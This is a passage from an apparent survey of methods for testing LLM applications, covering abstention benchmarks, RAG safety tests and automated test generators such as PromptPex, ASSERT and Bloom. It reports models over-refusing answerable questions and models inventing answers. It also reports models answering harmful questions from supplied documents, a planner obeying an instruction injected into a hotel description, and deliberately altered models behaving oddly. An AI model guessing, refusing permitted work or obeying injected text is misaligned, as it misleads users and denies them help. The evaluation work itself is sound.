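| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | between 65% and 79% | 59% | between 12% and 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Some of these figures follow from others. Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its guess rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% it did not get right, is therefore about 57%. For Opus 5.5, Artificial Analysis gives a guess rate of 50% and a net score of 48. If its accuracy is a, then a − 0.5(1 − a) = 0.48, so a is about 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second to Fable 5.2 on accuracy, so its accuracy must be between about 65% and 79%.

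The guess rate excludes questions that a model got right, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% means it answered at most about a fifth of all questions incorrectly. Argon has the fewest wrong answers in the table and by far the lowest accuracy.

Which of these models is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis subtracts one point per wrong answer, which puts Fable 5.2 first. Under the four-point penalty chosen for RAG systems by do Rosario and colleagues, Carbon and Argon each score about 0.40 per question, Fable 5.2 about 0.31, and Opus 5.5 slightly below zero. The order changes at a penalty of roughly three points.

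The guess rate also depends on the model's settings. Carbon's is 11% at high effort but 4% at medium, so a developer who changes the effort setting should run the abstention tests again. The choice of questions affects the rate too. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon in September on the older question set, but a month later its rate on version 1.1 was 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate only fell from 51% to 50%. For the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Faulty questions may explain part of Argon's drop. If the reference answer is wrong, a correct reply counts as a guess, and such cases make up a larger share of the counted guesses when a model makes few real ones.

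### Documents that lack the answer

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain when the documents they are given do not support an answer. Three native Japanese speakers, with some help from GPT-5, wrote 54 questions about invented companies and products, so that no model could answer from memory. Each question came with at least eight passages in random order. Some held the evidence, and others only shared words with the question. The researchers then removed the passages with the evidence and asked the same 54 questions again. They added three questions whose passages contradicted each other and three whose key passage broke off partway. The prompt told the models to answer from the passages and to say when they could not.

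Using each question in an answerable and an unanswerable form makes both kinds of mistake visible. These are the results on the Japanese originals for five of the fifteen models, which date mostly from 2025:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Failed to abstain, out of 60 | Wrongly abstained, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90.0% | 13 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 12 | 0 |
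| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.8% | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 24 | 11 |

o4-mini had the highest accuracy of all fifteen on answerable questions, and it failed on more than a fifth of the unanswerable ones. Sonnet 4 was the best at abstaining but also declined questions that the passages answered. In the English translation it wrongly abstained on 20 of the 54. A company that had tested only with missing evidence would have chosen Sonnet 4, and one that had tested only with answerable questions would have chosen o4-mini.

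Of the 60 questions in the abstention score, 54 are of the missing-evidence kind, so the score mostly measures whether models abstain when evidence is missing. Itai and colleagues describe the typical failure as a plausible invention with no basis in the passages. They also found that models often abstained wrongly when a large table was split across several passages that arrived out of order, even though all the evidence was there. A developer could fix that by changing how the application splits its documents, without replacing the model.

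### Harmful questions that the documents answer

An application may also need to decline a question that its documents do answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested this in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by asking five small open models 346 harmful questions, on subjects from fraud to weapons, whose answers appear in Wikipedia. They put the documents into the prompt themselves, so a poor retriever could not make a model look safe by missing the relevant page. They scored each reply's accuracy and harmfulness separately. For comparison, they also asked the models 1,000 ordinary questions whose answers were in the documents.

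| Model | Ordinary questions answered correctly, with documents | Harmful questions answered correctly, with documents | Harmful questions answered correctly, without documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 91.9% | 41.0% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1% | 74.9% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.8% | 41.3% | 6.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 84.4% | 90.7% | 26.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 82.9% | 15.9% |

Phi-4 and Gemma 3 score within two points of each other on ordinary questions, yet Gemma correctly answered nearly twice as many harmful ones. All five models answered many more harmful questions when the documents contained the answer, so a safety test of the model alone would have overstated the application's safety. The researchers did not test larger commercial models, which may behave differently, because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

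Refusals became more common when the documents were on unrelated safe topics, but in many cases the model's stated reason was that the documents did not mention the subject. Phi-4 declined one question about causing fatal car accidents on ethical grounds when it had no documents. When it had documents about gardening, it declined because they did not cover the subject. Both replies are safe, but the second does not show whether Phi-4 would still decline if the collection contained a relevant page. Similarly, the leave assistant might decline to say who in the team is on sick leave only because the search found no absence records, and the test would pass until somebody indexed them.

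When given documents on the right topic that lacked the answer, Qwen sometimes noted that the information was missing and then supplied it from memory. An oracle that searched replies for a phrase like "the documents do not contain" would wrongly pass such a reply.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three LLM judges to decide whether replies were harmful and took the majority verdict. On questions about fraud and scams, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of replies, while the other two judges flagged 14.8% and 16.2%. ShieldGemma works from four policies, none of them about fraud. A tester who used only ShieldGemma would have recorded almost no failures in this category.

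### Whether behavioural failures shrink as accuracy rises

For some properties they have to. Conflicting replies to two wordings of a question cannot both be right, so if a system's accuracy is a on the original wordings and b on the new ones, the share of questions on which its answer changes is at most

(1 − a) + (1 − b)

This limit falls from 40% when accuracy on both is 80% to 4% when it is 98%. Racharak and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the pass rates for rephrased questions and typos rose along with accuracy when the facts were supplied. The share of wrong abstentions is also limited, to 1 − a, because each one counts as a failure to answer correctly.

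The guess rate has no such limit, and a system with 99% accuracy can still have a guess rate of 100%. Accuracy on answerable questions also doesn't limit failures on unanswerable or harmful ones, because it isn't calculated from those questions. Only measurement can show whether these failures shrink as accuracy rises, and the measurements conflict.

Some behavioural tests show improvement. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a harder set of questions. A net score of 67 allows at most 16.5% wrong answers, so the rise cannot come from answering more questions indiscriminately. In RAG-Safety-Bench, models that did better on ordinary questions tended to answer fewer harmful ones,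 with a correlation of −0.70. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that a model that is good at extracting answers would extract harmful ones too. However, with only five models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.98 to +0.48, so the correlation is weak evidence in either direction.

Across the fifteen models in LIT-RAGBench, accuracy on answerable Japanese questions and success at abstaining correlate at about 0.7. Most of this correlation comes from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, which are poor at both. Without them, it falls to about 0.1. A model seems to need a certain level of ability to notice that evidence is missing, but beyond that level, higher accuracy does not seem to bring better abstention.

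In other results, more capable or more accurate models do not always guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' composite index of ability, but its guess rate was 59%, up from 50%. Carbon answers ten percentage points more questions correctly than Argon but guesses more often. Argon's accuracy on the older question set was five points lower than its predecessor's, and Artificial Analysis attributes Argon's higher overall ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. The model with the third-lowest guess rate on the current results page is LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by today's standards.

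A higher guess rate does not always mean more wrong answers. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 75% while its guess rate rises from 50% to 59%. Its wrong answers fall from 20% of all questions to about 15%, because there are fewer questions left to guess at. Users would see fewer wrong answers overall, but the model would be more likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer. For a leave assistant, the drop in wrong answers matters more if most employees ask about things the handbook covers, while the higher guess rate matters more if many ask about things it omits.

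In the CheckList results, RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT overall but did worse on some behavioural tests. RoBERTa classified film reviews as positive or negative with 94.8% accuracy, against 92.7% for BERT. It also failed only 7.2% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", while BERT failed 84.8%. But when Ribeiro and colleagues added an insult to a tweet, RoBERTa's score wrongly became more positive in 13.2% of cases, while BERT's never did.

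On this evidence, instability and simple misreadings tend to become less common as models improve. Whether a system abstains when it should depends much more on how developers train and configure it, as the gap between the Gemini models and their competitors suggests. A company that moves its assistant to a more accurate model should therefore expect worse results on some abstention tests.

### How often the tested situations occur

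None of these tests uses a random sample of real questions. Artificial Analysis removes questions once models can answer them easily. More than half of the questions in LIT-RAGBench are ones a system should not answer straightforwardly, and every question in the main part of RAG-Safety-Bench is harmful. These choices make failures easier to find, but the results do not show how many users would encounter one.

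To estimate that, a developer needs to know q, the share of employees' real questions that, like those in the test, the handbook does not answer. If the assistant wrongly answers a fraction r of those, invented answers make up q × r of all its replies. o4-mini failed 13 times out of 60, so r is about 22%. At that rate, about one reply in 460 is invented if q is 1%, and about one in 23 if q is 20%.

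The choice between two models can also depend on the share of questions that are unanswerable. On the Japanese questions, Sonnet 4 answered 5% of the unanswerable ones and abstained on 15% of the answerable ones, compared with 22% and 2% for o4-mini. If both mistakes are equally bad, Sonnet 4 is the better choice only when more than about 44% of questions are unanswerable. If an invented answer is four times as bad as a needless refusal, that threshold falls to about 16%. Neither benchmark scores nor a larger test suite can establish whether a particular company is above the threshold, because that depends on what its employees ask.

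## Experiments with tests generated from a written specification

Public benchmarks do not cover a company's own rules, but the company has usually written them down. The leave assistant's rules are in the developers' standing instructions, the HR policy and perhaps a launch checklist. Four test generators published since March 2025 use LLMs to turn this kind of text into test cases. The people who built each generator also produced its published results and chose what to compare it with, and the choice of comparison affects how impressive the results look.

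### What people write before generation starts

*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) requires the least writing from developers because it takes a prompt they already have and generates tests of whether a model follows it. *Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks* (Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Fujitsu Research that starts with a description of the whole application, its documents and its tools.

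The other two generators work from a user's description of behaviour. Microsoft released the open-source tool ASSERT in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, users describe required and forbidden behaviours, add context about the application, and name the conditions the tests should vary. Anthropic's Bloom handles one behaviour at a time. Its user writes a "seed", a configuration file that describes the behaviour, specifies the models and conversation length, and can include example transcripts (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*).

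| Generator | What people supply | Example for the leave assistant | What people can correct before the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPex | The prompt | The standing instructions | The rules that the tool extracts |
| Fujitsu method | A description of the application, its documents and its tools | "Answers employees' questions about leave", the handbook, the two tools | The scenarios, then the questions and answers |
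| ASSERT | Behaviours, context, conditions to vary, grading criteria | "Must not file a request unless the employee asks", types of contract | The list of allowed and forbidden behaviours |
| Bloom | One behaviour, settings, optional examples | "Gives up a correct answer when the employee disputes it" | A sample of scenarios |

How much the developer writes down limits what the tests can check. If the standing instructions never mention other people's sick leave, PromptPex has no rule about it to test unless a developer adds one. Microsoft found that coverage depends largely on this early stage, because vague descriptions of behaviour lead to vague tests. With Bloom, most of the human effort comes after the first draft. Users generate a few scenarios, read them, and revise the seed until the scenarios capture what they meant before starting a large run.

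### From rules to inputs that may break them

PromptPex works in four steps. The paper's running example is a prompt that asks a model to label the part of speech of one word in a sentence.

First, an LLM extracts an *input specification*, which describes what counts as a valid input. Here, a valid input is a sentence and a single word from it. The LLM then extracts *output rules*, which anyone can check from the output alone. For example, the output must contain only the label, and it must be "Unknown" if none of the listed labels fits.

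In the second step, an LLM writes the opposite of each rule. The opposite of "only the label" might be "the label together with its full name". In the third step, the tool generates tests from both the rules and their opposites, all with valid inputs. One test uses the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb and might lead a model to give two labels. Finally, the tool runs the tests on one or more models, and an LLM judge decides whether each output complies with the prompt.

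The opposite rules are useful because they suggest legitimate inputs that make a violation likely. Suppose the leave assistant has to link to the handbook in every reply about an entitlement. The opposite rule is to reply without a link, and a test based on it might be "Just yes or no: can I carry over five days?" An employee could easily ask that, and a model that follows the request too closely will leave out the link.

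The extracted rules can also expose gaps in the prompt. Some models interpreted the example prompt's instruction "Return only the part of speech tag" as ruling out the full name of the part of speech, but still explained their choice. In the first version of the experiment, an LLM judge traced 89% of the rules back to the prompts. Many of the rest were rules the model had added to fill gaps, such as one requiring a news classifier to output only the category name. A developer who disagrees with such a rule has found an ambiguity in the prompt without running a test.

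PromptPex's judge, however, receives the prompt and the output but not the input, so it checks whether the output follows the prompt, not whether it is correct. If a model labels a noun as a verb, the output passes as long as it is a single label from the list. A leave assistant could likewise give the wrong number of days and pass every test of its format. PromptPex also does not generate retrieved passages or conversations, so a developer of a RAG application would have to supply the passages. GitHub's *Models CLI now auto-generates test cases and an evaluator* (2025) announced a command based on PromptPex, which brought it to ordinary developers.

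ASSERT also starts by making the rules explicit, but it produces a taxonomy of behaviours, each marked as allowed or not allowed. An LLM writes the taxonomy by surveying earlier work on the behaviour, comparing several possible definitions and choosing a detailed one. A policy expert can then edit the taxonomy. In the travel-planning example on the ASSERT website, planning a trip within the budget is allowed, while inventing hotel prices or skipping the budget check is not.

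ASSERT then generates single prompts and longer conversations, some ordinary and some adversarial, and spreads them over the conditions the developer has named, which in the leave example could be contract type and length of service. When the tests run, ASSERT records a trace, which includes tool calls, retrieved passages, intermediate steps and the final reply. An LLM judge grades the trace against the taxonomy. If the leave assistant filed a request when an employee only asked what would happen, the verdict would cite the policy and the tool call that broke it. A reviewer can then check the verdict without reading the whole trace, and can more easily tell a wrong policy from a wrong judgement.

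### Choosing 30 scenarios from 300

The Fujitsu method writes its specifications in a format that software teams already use, with a scenario, a "given", a "when" and a "then". One for the leave assistant might be:

- Scenario: carry-over after a change of contract
- Given: the employee has moved to part-time work
- When: the employee asks how many days carry over
- Then: the reply gives the limit for part-time staff

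An LLM writes the scenarios one at a time. Its prompt contains the scenarios it has already written, along with instructions not to repeat them and to write plausible but complex situations. Bhagat and colleagues generate 300 scenarios for each application and keep 30.

There are about 10⁴¹ ways to choose 30 scenarios from 300, so no computer can compare them all. Bhagat and colleagues instead give each possible selection S a score:

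F(S) = log det(K + λI) + α × (number of documents covered)

K is a square table of similarities between the selected scenarios. An embedding model turns each scenario into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two scenarios whose lists are a distance d apart have similarity exp(−γd²), which is 1 for identical scenarios and close to 0 for unrelated ones. γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Adding λI increases each diagonal entry of K by λ. α sets how much weight a document gets.

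The determinant, det, is a number calculated from the table, and is larger when the scenarios are less alike. For two scenarios with similarity s, K has ones on the diagonal and s elsewhere, so its determinant is 1 − s². Bhagat and colleagues set λ to 1, which changes the determinant to 4 − s².

| Pair of scenarios | Similarity | Determinant of K | Determinant with λ = 1 | Its natural logarithm |
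|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over for full-time staff; carry-over for part-time staff | 0.9 | 0.19 | 3.19 | 1.16 |
| Carry-over for full-time staff; booking three days off | 0.2 | 0.96 | 3.96 | 1.38 |

The method selects scenarios greedily, adding whichever one raises F the most until it has 30. Suppose it has already chosen carry-over for full-time staff, which scores log 2, or 0.69. Adding the part-time version would raise the diversity term by 0.47, and adding the booking scenario would raise it by 0.68. If both would bring in the same number of new documents, the method adds the booking scenario.

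Greedy selection can miss the best set, but a theorem from 1978 limits how much it loses. The score of the greedy selection is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible score for a selection of that size. This holds under three conditions:

- An empty selection scores zero.
- Adding a scenario never lowers the score.
- Returns diminish, so a scenario adds no more to a large selection than to a smaller one contained in it.

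The second condition depends on λ. Without λ, a single scenario scores log 1 = 0, and the pair with similarity 0.9 scores log 0.19 ≈ −1.66. Adding the second scenario lowers the score, so the theorem does not apply. With λ = 1, adding a scenario never lowers the diversity term, and the guarantee holds.

It guarantees only a high value of F, which measures variety and document coverage, not how many faults the tests find. It also applies to the 30 scenarios rather than the final suite, because Bhagat and colleagues then drop the scenarios for which they cannot find suitable documents, usually leaving 10 to 15.

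With λ = 1, a new scenario can raise the diversity term by at most log 2, or about 0.69. If α is 1, covering one more document adds 1, which is more than any possible difference in diversity, so the method mainly maximises coverage and uses diversity to break ties. A team that cares more about unusual situations than about covering every page of the handbook would need a much smaller α.

For an assistant that answers questions about celebrities, the scenarios chosen by the greedy method were relevant to 335 documents, compared with 221 for 30 scenarios chosen at random. A simpler method, which favours scenarios far from those already chosen, also reached 335. Its total distance between scenarios was 195, compared with 199 for the greedy method and 156 for random choice. Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding near-repeats, and the greedy method's particular formula adds little.

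### From a scenario to a conversation

A scenario about "a celebrity" needs names and facts before it can test anything. For each remaining scenario, Bhagat and colleagues retrieve related documents and build a graph that links two documents if both mention the same person, place or other named thing, and two tables if they share a field. The program then follows the links to find chains of five documents, and an LLM uses each chain to write a conversation of seven questions with reference answers.

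One example in the paper compares two athletes. The first question describes Michael Jordan without naming him, the second does the same for Bill Russell, and the third asks what connects the two players with the NBA. To answer the third question, the application has to work out which players the first two describe. Each of the 15 scenarios has ten conversations containing 70 questions in total, which makes 1,050 questions overall. LLMs correct some of the answers and check that the conversation fits the scenario. People then check that the documents answer the questions and that the questions match the scenario.

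These conversations are fixed in advance, so the seventh question is the same however the application answers the first six. Bloom writes the user's side of the conversation as it goes. Gupta and colleagues divide the work into four stages:

1. *Understanding.* An LLM reads the description of the behaviour and any examples, and writes a fuller account of what to look for.
2. *Ideation.* An LLM invents scenarios in which the behaviour might appear, including the user, the setting and the tools.
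3. *Rollout.* An LLM plays the user and makes up the results of any tool calls, while the target system replies. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
4. *Judgment.* An LLM judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared, and another LLM summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. In a test of whether the leave assistant yields to pressure, the simulated employee could ask about carry-over, receive the right answer, and then dispute it in a way that fits the assistant's reply, which a fixed script cannot do.

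The drawback is that two versions of an assistant will face different questions. Gupta and colleagues therefore want users to publish the seed with every result. They also advise against using Bloom to check objective correctness or to run tests that change exactly one word, which include most invariance tests. If a developer needs identical conditions, Bloom can repeat fixed single questions. But because it invents the tool results, it would not reveal that the real leave-balance tool returns last year's figure.

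### Failure rates on the same documents

In their headline comparison, Bhagat and colleagues report that the celebrity assistant, using GPT-4o with a simple retriever, had a failure rate of 63.2% on one generated scenario, about celebrities' influence on politics, and an average of 24.6% over QuAC, a dataset of conversations that people wrote about Wikipedia pages. The average hides QuAC's own difficult parts, so comparing it with a single scenario makes the generated tests look harder relative to QuAC than they are.

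Bhagat and colleagues also ran a fairer experiment. They took four scenarios, found the Wikipedia pages the generator had used for each, and kept only the QuAC questions about those pages. They generated other questions from the same pages with MT-CQA, an earlier generator that starts from documents. A version of the assistant that can search several times before it replies answered the questions, and people graded its answers.

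| Subject of the pages | QuAC | MT-CQA | Fujitsu method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early life and education | 40.1% | 24.4% | 34.4% |
| Influence on politics | 15.1% | 10.1% | 35.0% |
| Comparing sports achievements | 8.8% | 9.8% | 24.4% |
| Music and society | 25.2% | 12.1% | 35.0% |
| Average failure rate | 22.3% | 14.1% | 32.2% |

On the same pages, the assistant failed on generated questions about 1.4 times as often as on QuAC's, compared with 2.6 times in the headline figures. The human-written questions were harder on early life and education. The results look similar for a second assistant, which answers questions about sport. It failed on 44.0% of generated questions and 32.2% of those from HybriDialogue, a human-written dataset. The human-written questions were again slightly harder on one of the four subjects.

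The choice of judge probably explains another part of the headline result. On the same four scenarios, the same version of the celebrity assistant had failure rates between 46% and 59% when an LLM judged it, and between 24% and 35% when people did. If the two sets of conversations were comparable, the LLM judge rejected many answers that people would have accepted.

The remaining difference is real, but it is partly due to the method's design, because the prompt specifies complex scenarios and the graph forces questions to draw on several documents. The celebrity assistant failed 52.3% of the time with two documents in the chain and 59.3% with four. It is unclear whether users ask such questions. Reviewers of the scenarios for a third application, an airline assistant, considered only 65% of them relevant to what a customer would need.

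The differences between scenarios are more useful to the airline's developers than any comparison with a benchmark, because they show where to start fixing the assistant. It failed 10% of questions about baggage policy, 40% of those about compensation for delays, and 78.6% of those about flights between time zones. In the time-zone conversations, it sometimes called the wrong tool or passed the wrong input to the tool that runs code.

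### Against a simpler generator

Bhagat and colleagues compared their tests mainly with existing datasets. A developer might instead want to know whether an elaborate generator produces better tests than an LLM told to "write some tests for this prompt". PromptPex and ASSERT each report that comparison.

For the PromptPex baseline, Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues gave an LLM the prompt and asked for valid, varied and challenging tests, without first extracting any rules. They revised this request several times to make the baseline competitive. They measured *non-compliance*, the share of tests on which the judge found that the output violated the prompt, and treated a higher share as better. The current version of *PromptPex*, from February 2026, covers 22 prompts and four models. PromptPex's tests consistently led to more non-compliant outputs than the baseline's.

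The first version of the experiment, with eight prompts and four models that are now old, shows how the size of the advantage can vary:

| Model | PromptPex | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51% | 50% |

The average advantage is about 5.5 percentage points, but it is uneven. PromptPex had the higher rate in 18 of the 32 combinations of prompt and model, the baseline had the higher rate in seven, and they tied in seven. More than half of the total advantage comes from one prompt, which asks for a list of the names and topics in a text. Without that prompt, the average falls to about three points.

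The opposite rules had a larger effect: tests generated from them had a non-compliance rate 8.5 percentage points higher, on average, than tests generated from the rules themselves. For Gemma, the rate was 21% with the opposite rules and 4% with the original ones. This is good evidence for deliberately trying to break each rule, at least to get more failures. The researchers ran each test only once on each model, so they did not measure how much of these differences came from variation between runs.

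Microsoft compared ASSERT with an in-house baseline that started from the same written description. The study tested three models on five behaviours, including flattery, unsafe health advice and misuse of tools.

| Measure | ASSERT compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Share of the intended behaviour space covered | about 1.2 times |
| Cases where a model did something worth inspecting | about 1.5 times |
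| Separation between stronger and weaker systems | more than 4 times |
| Cases where every model behaved the same way | about half |
| Distinct patterns of failure | about twice |

Microsoft treats the last figure as only a rough indication, because people can group failures in different ways. The other figures are also hard to interpret because they are given only as ratios. Coverage of 1.2 times the baseline's could mean a rise from 50% to 60% or from 80% to 96%, and a developer would value those differently. Still, this study evaluates suites on more criteria than the PromptPex experiment does, because it measures whether the tests cover different parts of the specification and distinguish between systems, as well as whether they produce failures.

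Halving the number of test cases where every model behaved the same way helps someone choosing between models, because those cases do not affect the choice. The benefit is less clear for a company with one application. If all three models refuse to reveal who is on sick leave, the company still needs that test case to detect whether a later change to the prompt breaks the behaviour.

### Opposite failures in five travel-planning cases

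Microsoft's worked example for ASSERT is a travel planner with five tools, which search for flights and hotels, check the weather and travel warnings, and validate the budget. The specification lists three kinds of quality failure, such as inventing a flight number, and three kinds of safety failure, such as obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a hotel description.

The developers also wrote two yes/no questions for the judge, one about whether the assistant committed any of the listed failures and one about whether it over-refused. On the same five cases, the planner had a policy-violation rate of 60% and an over-refusal rate of 40%.

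Microsoft points out that a single combined score would hide that the planner fails both by violating policy and by refusing requests. A developer who saw only the violations might add stricter instructions and make the refusals worse, while one who saw only the refusals might loosen the instructions and allow more invented prices.

The percentages carry little information because they come from so few cases. The configuration on the *ASSERT* website asks for three single prompts and two conversations, so 60% is three of five cases and 40% is two. Even if the cases were a random sample, three failures out of five would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and two out of five with about 5% to 85%.

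Five cases also cannot cover the conditions listed in the configuration. It has five example travellers, such as a family with young children, and five example trips, such as a last-minute emergency. With six kinds of failure, that makes 150 combinations. A real run would need many more cases, or a decision about which combinations matter most.

Microsoft later used ASSERT to test a demonstration agent for bank staff. The tests revealed an authorisation check that worked correctly but protected only one of the bank's services. They also revealed coercive requests that the agent could not reliably distinguish from legitimate ones from structured fields alone. Microsoft presents these results as an illustration of the method, not as an estimate of how often such failures happen in production. Even so, one failing case is enough to reveal the authorisation gap, whatever the failure rate.

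### Finding faults that researchers put there

The comparisons so far did not use systems whose faults the researchers already knew, but Gupta and colleagues came closer by making ten altered versions of Claude models. Each was given a system prompt, which the user does not see, with instructions to behave in one odd way. One attributed moral worth to inanimate objects, and another became more excitable as the conversation went on. Bloom generated 50 conversations for each altered model and 50 for the ordinary one, and repeated this three times. The LLMs that ran and judged the conversations did not receive the hidden instructions.

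Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten altered models from their ordinary versions. For the moral worth of objects, for example, Anthropic's chart shows an elicitation rate of about 70% for the altered model and near 0% for the ordinary one. The exception was self-promotion, where the two rates were similar. The researchers read the conversations and found that the ordinary model already promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

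This is better evidence than a high failure rate, because both versions would tend to fail unfair tests. But the experiment was fairly easy, because the altered models received exactly the same description of the behaviour that Bloom used to design its scenarios, so the tests closely matched the fault. Faults in a real application rarely come with a description. If the leave assistant yields to employees only when they mention a manager, a seed that describes "giving in to pressure" might never lead to a scenario that mentions one.

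The rates were also well below 100% for some behaviours. A model instructed to defer to users did so in about 44% of the conversations. A developer who finds a rate of 10% therefore cannot conclude that a fault is minor, since the scenarios may be poor at triggering it.

The results also depend on which LLM generates the tests. When Gupta and colleagues asked four models to write political questions for a test of bias, the mix of topics was similar across models, but the political slant differed. Nearly all of GPT-5's questions were neutral, while Grok 4 wrote many more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did. Giving the generator access to web search also made the questions mostly neutral.

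The model that plays the user can matter even more. In another experiment, only this model changed, while the scenarios and judge stayed the same. With GPT-5 as the user, the excitable model scored about one point higher than the ordinary one on the ten-point scale, compared with about six points higher with the other models. A tester who had used only GPT-5 as the user might have concluded that the excitable model was nearly normal.

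Rankings are somewhat more stable than rates. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how often they favoured their own work when acting as a judge, then changed Bloom's settings and ranked the models again. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every setting gives the same order and 0 if the rankings show no overall agreement.

| Setting varied | Kendall's W | p-value |
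|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Length of the conversation | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| How much the generating model reasons | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Anthropic's announcement describes the rankings as largely consistent. This is fair for Sonnet 4.5, the least biased model, which kept its place in nearly every setting. But it overstates how consistent the other models' places were when the amount of reasoning changed, since agreement as weak as 0.38 could easily arise by chance among four models.

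A company that uses such a generator to compare two versions of its application should therefore keep the generating model and its settings fixed. Otherwise a drop in the failure rate might come from easier questions. The company could also save the generated conversations and rerun the opening questions, though this would lose some of the adaptation that makes Bloom useful.

### Why more failures do not make a better suite

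Bhagat and colleagues and PromptPex both treat a higher failure rate as evidence of better tests. This is partly reasonable, because a suite that every system passes reveals nothing to fix, and people have limited time to read results. But a generator can also raise the failure rate without making the tests more useful.

One is to write faulty tests. Bhagat and colleagues give an example in which the assistant must identify musicians who have been active for five decades and whose work reflects a sense of social justice. Many musicians fit that description, and the assistant may fail for naming one who is not in the reference answer. They count such cases as failures, but for a developer these are mostly false alarms.

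Invalid inputs have a similar effect. In the first PromptPex experiment, a second LLM judge considered the inputs valid in only 73% of the tests that led to non-compliant outputs. Averaged over the four models, 25% of PromptPex's tests led to non-compliance, so roughly 18% were failures on valid inputs. The baseline's rate was about 20% before any validity check. Some of the baseline's inputs were presumably invalid too, so this does not show that the baseline was better, but PromptPex's advantage of 5.5 points could shrink or disappear if only failures on valid inputs were counted for both.

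A generator can also find the same fault repeatedly. Suppose two suites of 100 cases test the leave assistant, and a developer reads every failure:

| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed cases | 40 | 20 |
| False alarms | 15 | 2 |
| Confirmed failures | 25 | 18 |
| Distinct faults | 3 | 9 |

Suite A has twice the failure rate, but Suite B gives the developer three times as many faults to fix and half as many failures to read. To compare two generators fairly, testers would need to run both on the same application and documents, take the same number of cases from each, have people discard invalid cases, and count distinct faults. None of the four sets of experiments does all of this, but the same-document comparison by Bhagat and colleagues controls the source material and uses human graders, and Microsoft's study counts distinct patterns of failure.

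A test can also be good if the system passes it. *Fig* (2026), which generates games to study how AI agents behave, asked two reviewers whether each scenario offered a real opportunity for the behaviour, a real alternative, and enough evidence to judge the outcome. It told them that the behaviour did not have to appear, and 54 of their 60 ratings were "good test". By this standard, the question "Who in my team is on sick leave?" is a good test of the leave assistant even if the assistant always declines, because it could have looked up the answer and the log would show whether it did.

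## Experiments with tests generated from documents or by search

The leave assistant's specification requires it to answer from the handbook but doesn't include the handbook's full text. To test whether the assistant gets the handbook's contents right, developers can give an LLM the documents and have it write questions about them. Developers can also search for failures with a program that runs some tests, finds which came closest to failing, and creates similar ones.

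### From a passage to a test case

Suppose the handbook contains the sentence "Employees must give HR at least eight weeks' written notice of parental leave." An LLM receives this passage with instructions to write a question that it answers. The result has three parts:

- Question: "We're having a baby. How far ahead do I need to tell HR about my leave?"
- Reference answer: at least eight weeks, in writing
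- Evidence: the handbook sentence and its position in the document

With the evidence link, a tester can check whether the retriever fetched the right passage, and a reviewer can check the reference answer without searching the handbook.

To create a false-premise question, the generator keeps the evidence and changes the question: "We're having a baby. HR only needs two weeks' notice, so does it have to be in writing?" An acceptable reply must now correct the notice period from two weeks to eight. In CoverSynth, Sharma and colleagues run two separate LLM checks on each such change. The first confirms that the documents contradict the premise, and the second looks for a passage that resolves the question anyway. If another page allowed two weeks' notice when a baby arrives early, the second check could find it and the generator would discard the test.

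An LLM that writes a question from a passage tends to reuse the passage's words. "How many weeks' written notice of parental leave must employees give HR?" shares ten of its twelve words with the handbook sentence. The question about having a baby shares only two of its sixteen, "HR" and "leave", so it is a harder test for a retriever that matches words. CoverSynth therefore requests a rewrite when the word overlap exceeds 0.5. It also has an LLM check for distinctive phrases copied from the source and for questions that list possible answers, such as "Is it two weeks or eight?"

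### Varying the question and the user

DataMorgana, a generator from the Technology Innovation Institute, varies the wording from the start. Its user writes a configuration file that describes types of question and types of user in plain language and sets how often each should occur. For each test, the tool draws one type from each list and picks a document at random. An LLM writes three candidate questions with answers, and the tool filters them and keeps one. The same handbook sentence could lead to any of these:

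| Settings | Question |
|---|---|
| Novice, mentions own situation, full sentence, own words | "We're having a baby. How far ahead do I need to tell HR about my leave?" |
| Expert, no background, search query, handbook's words | "parental leave written notice period" |
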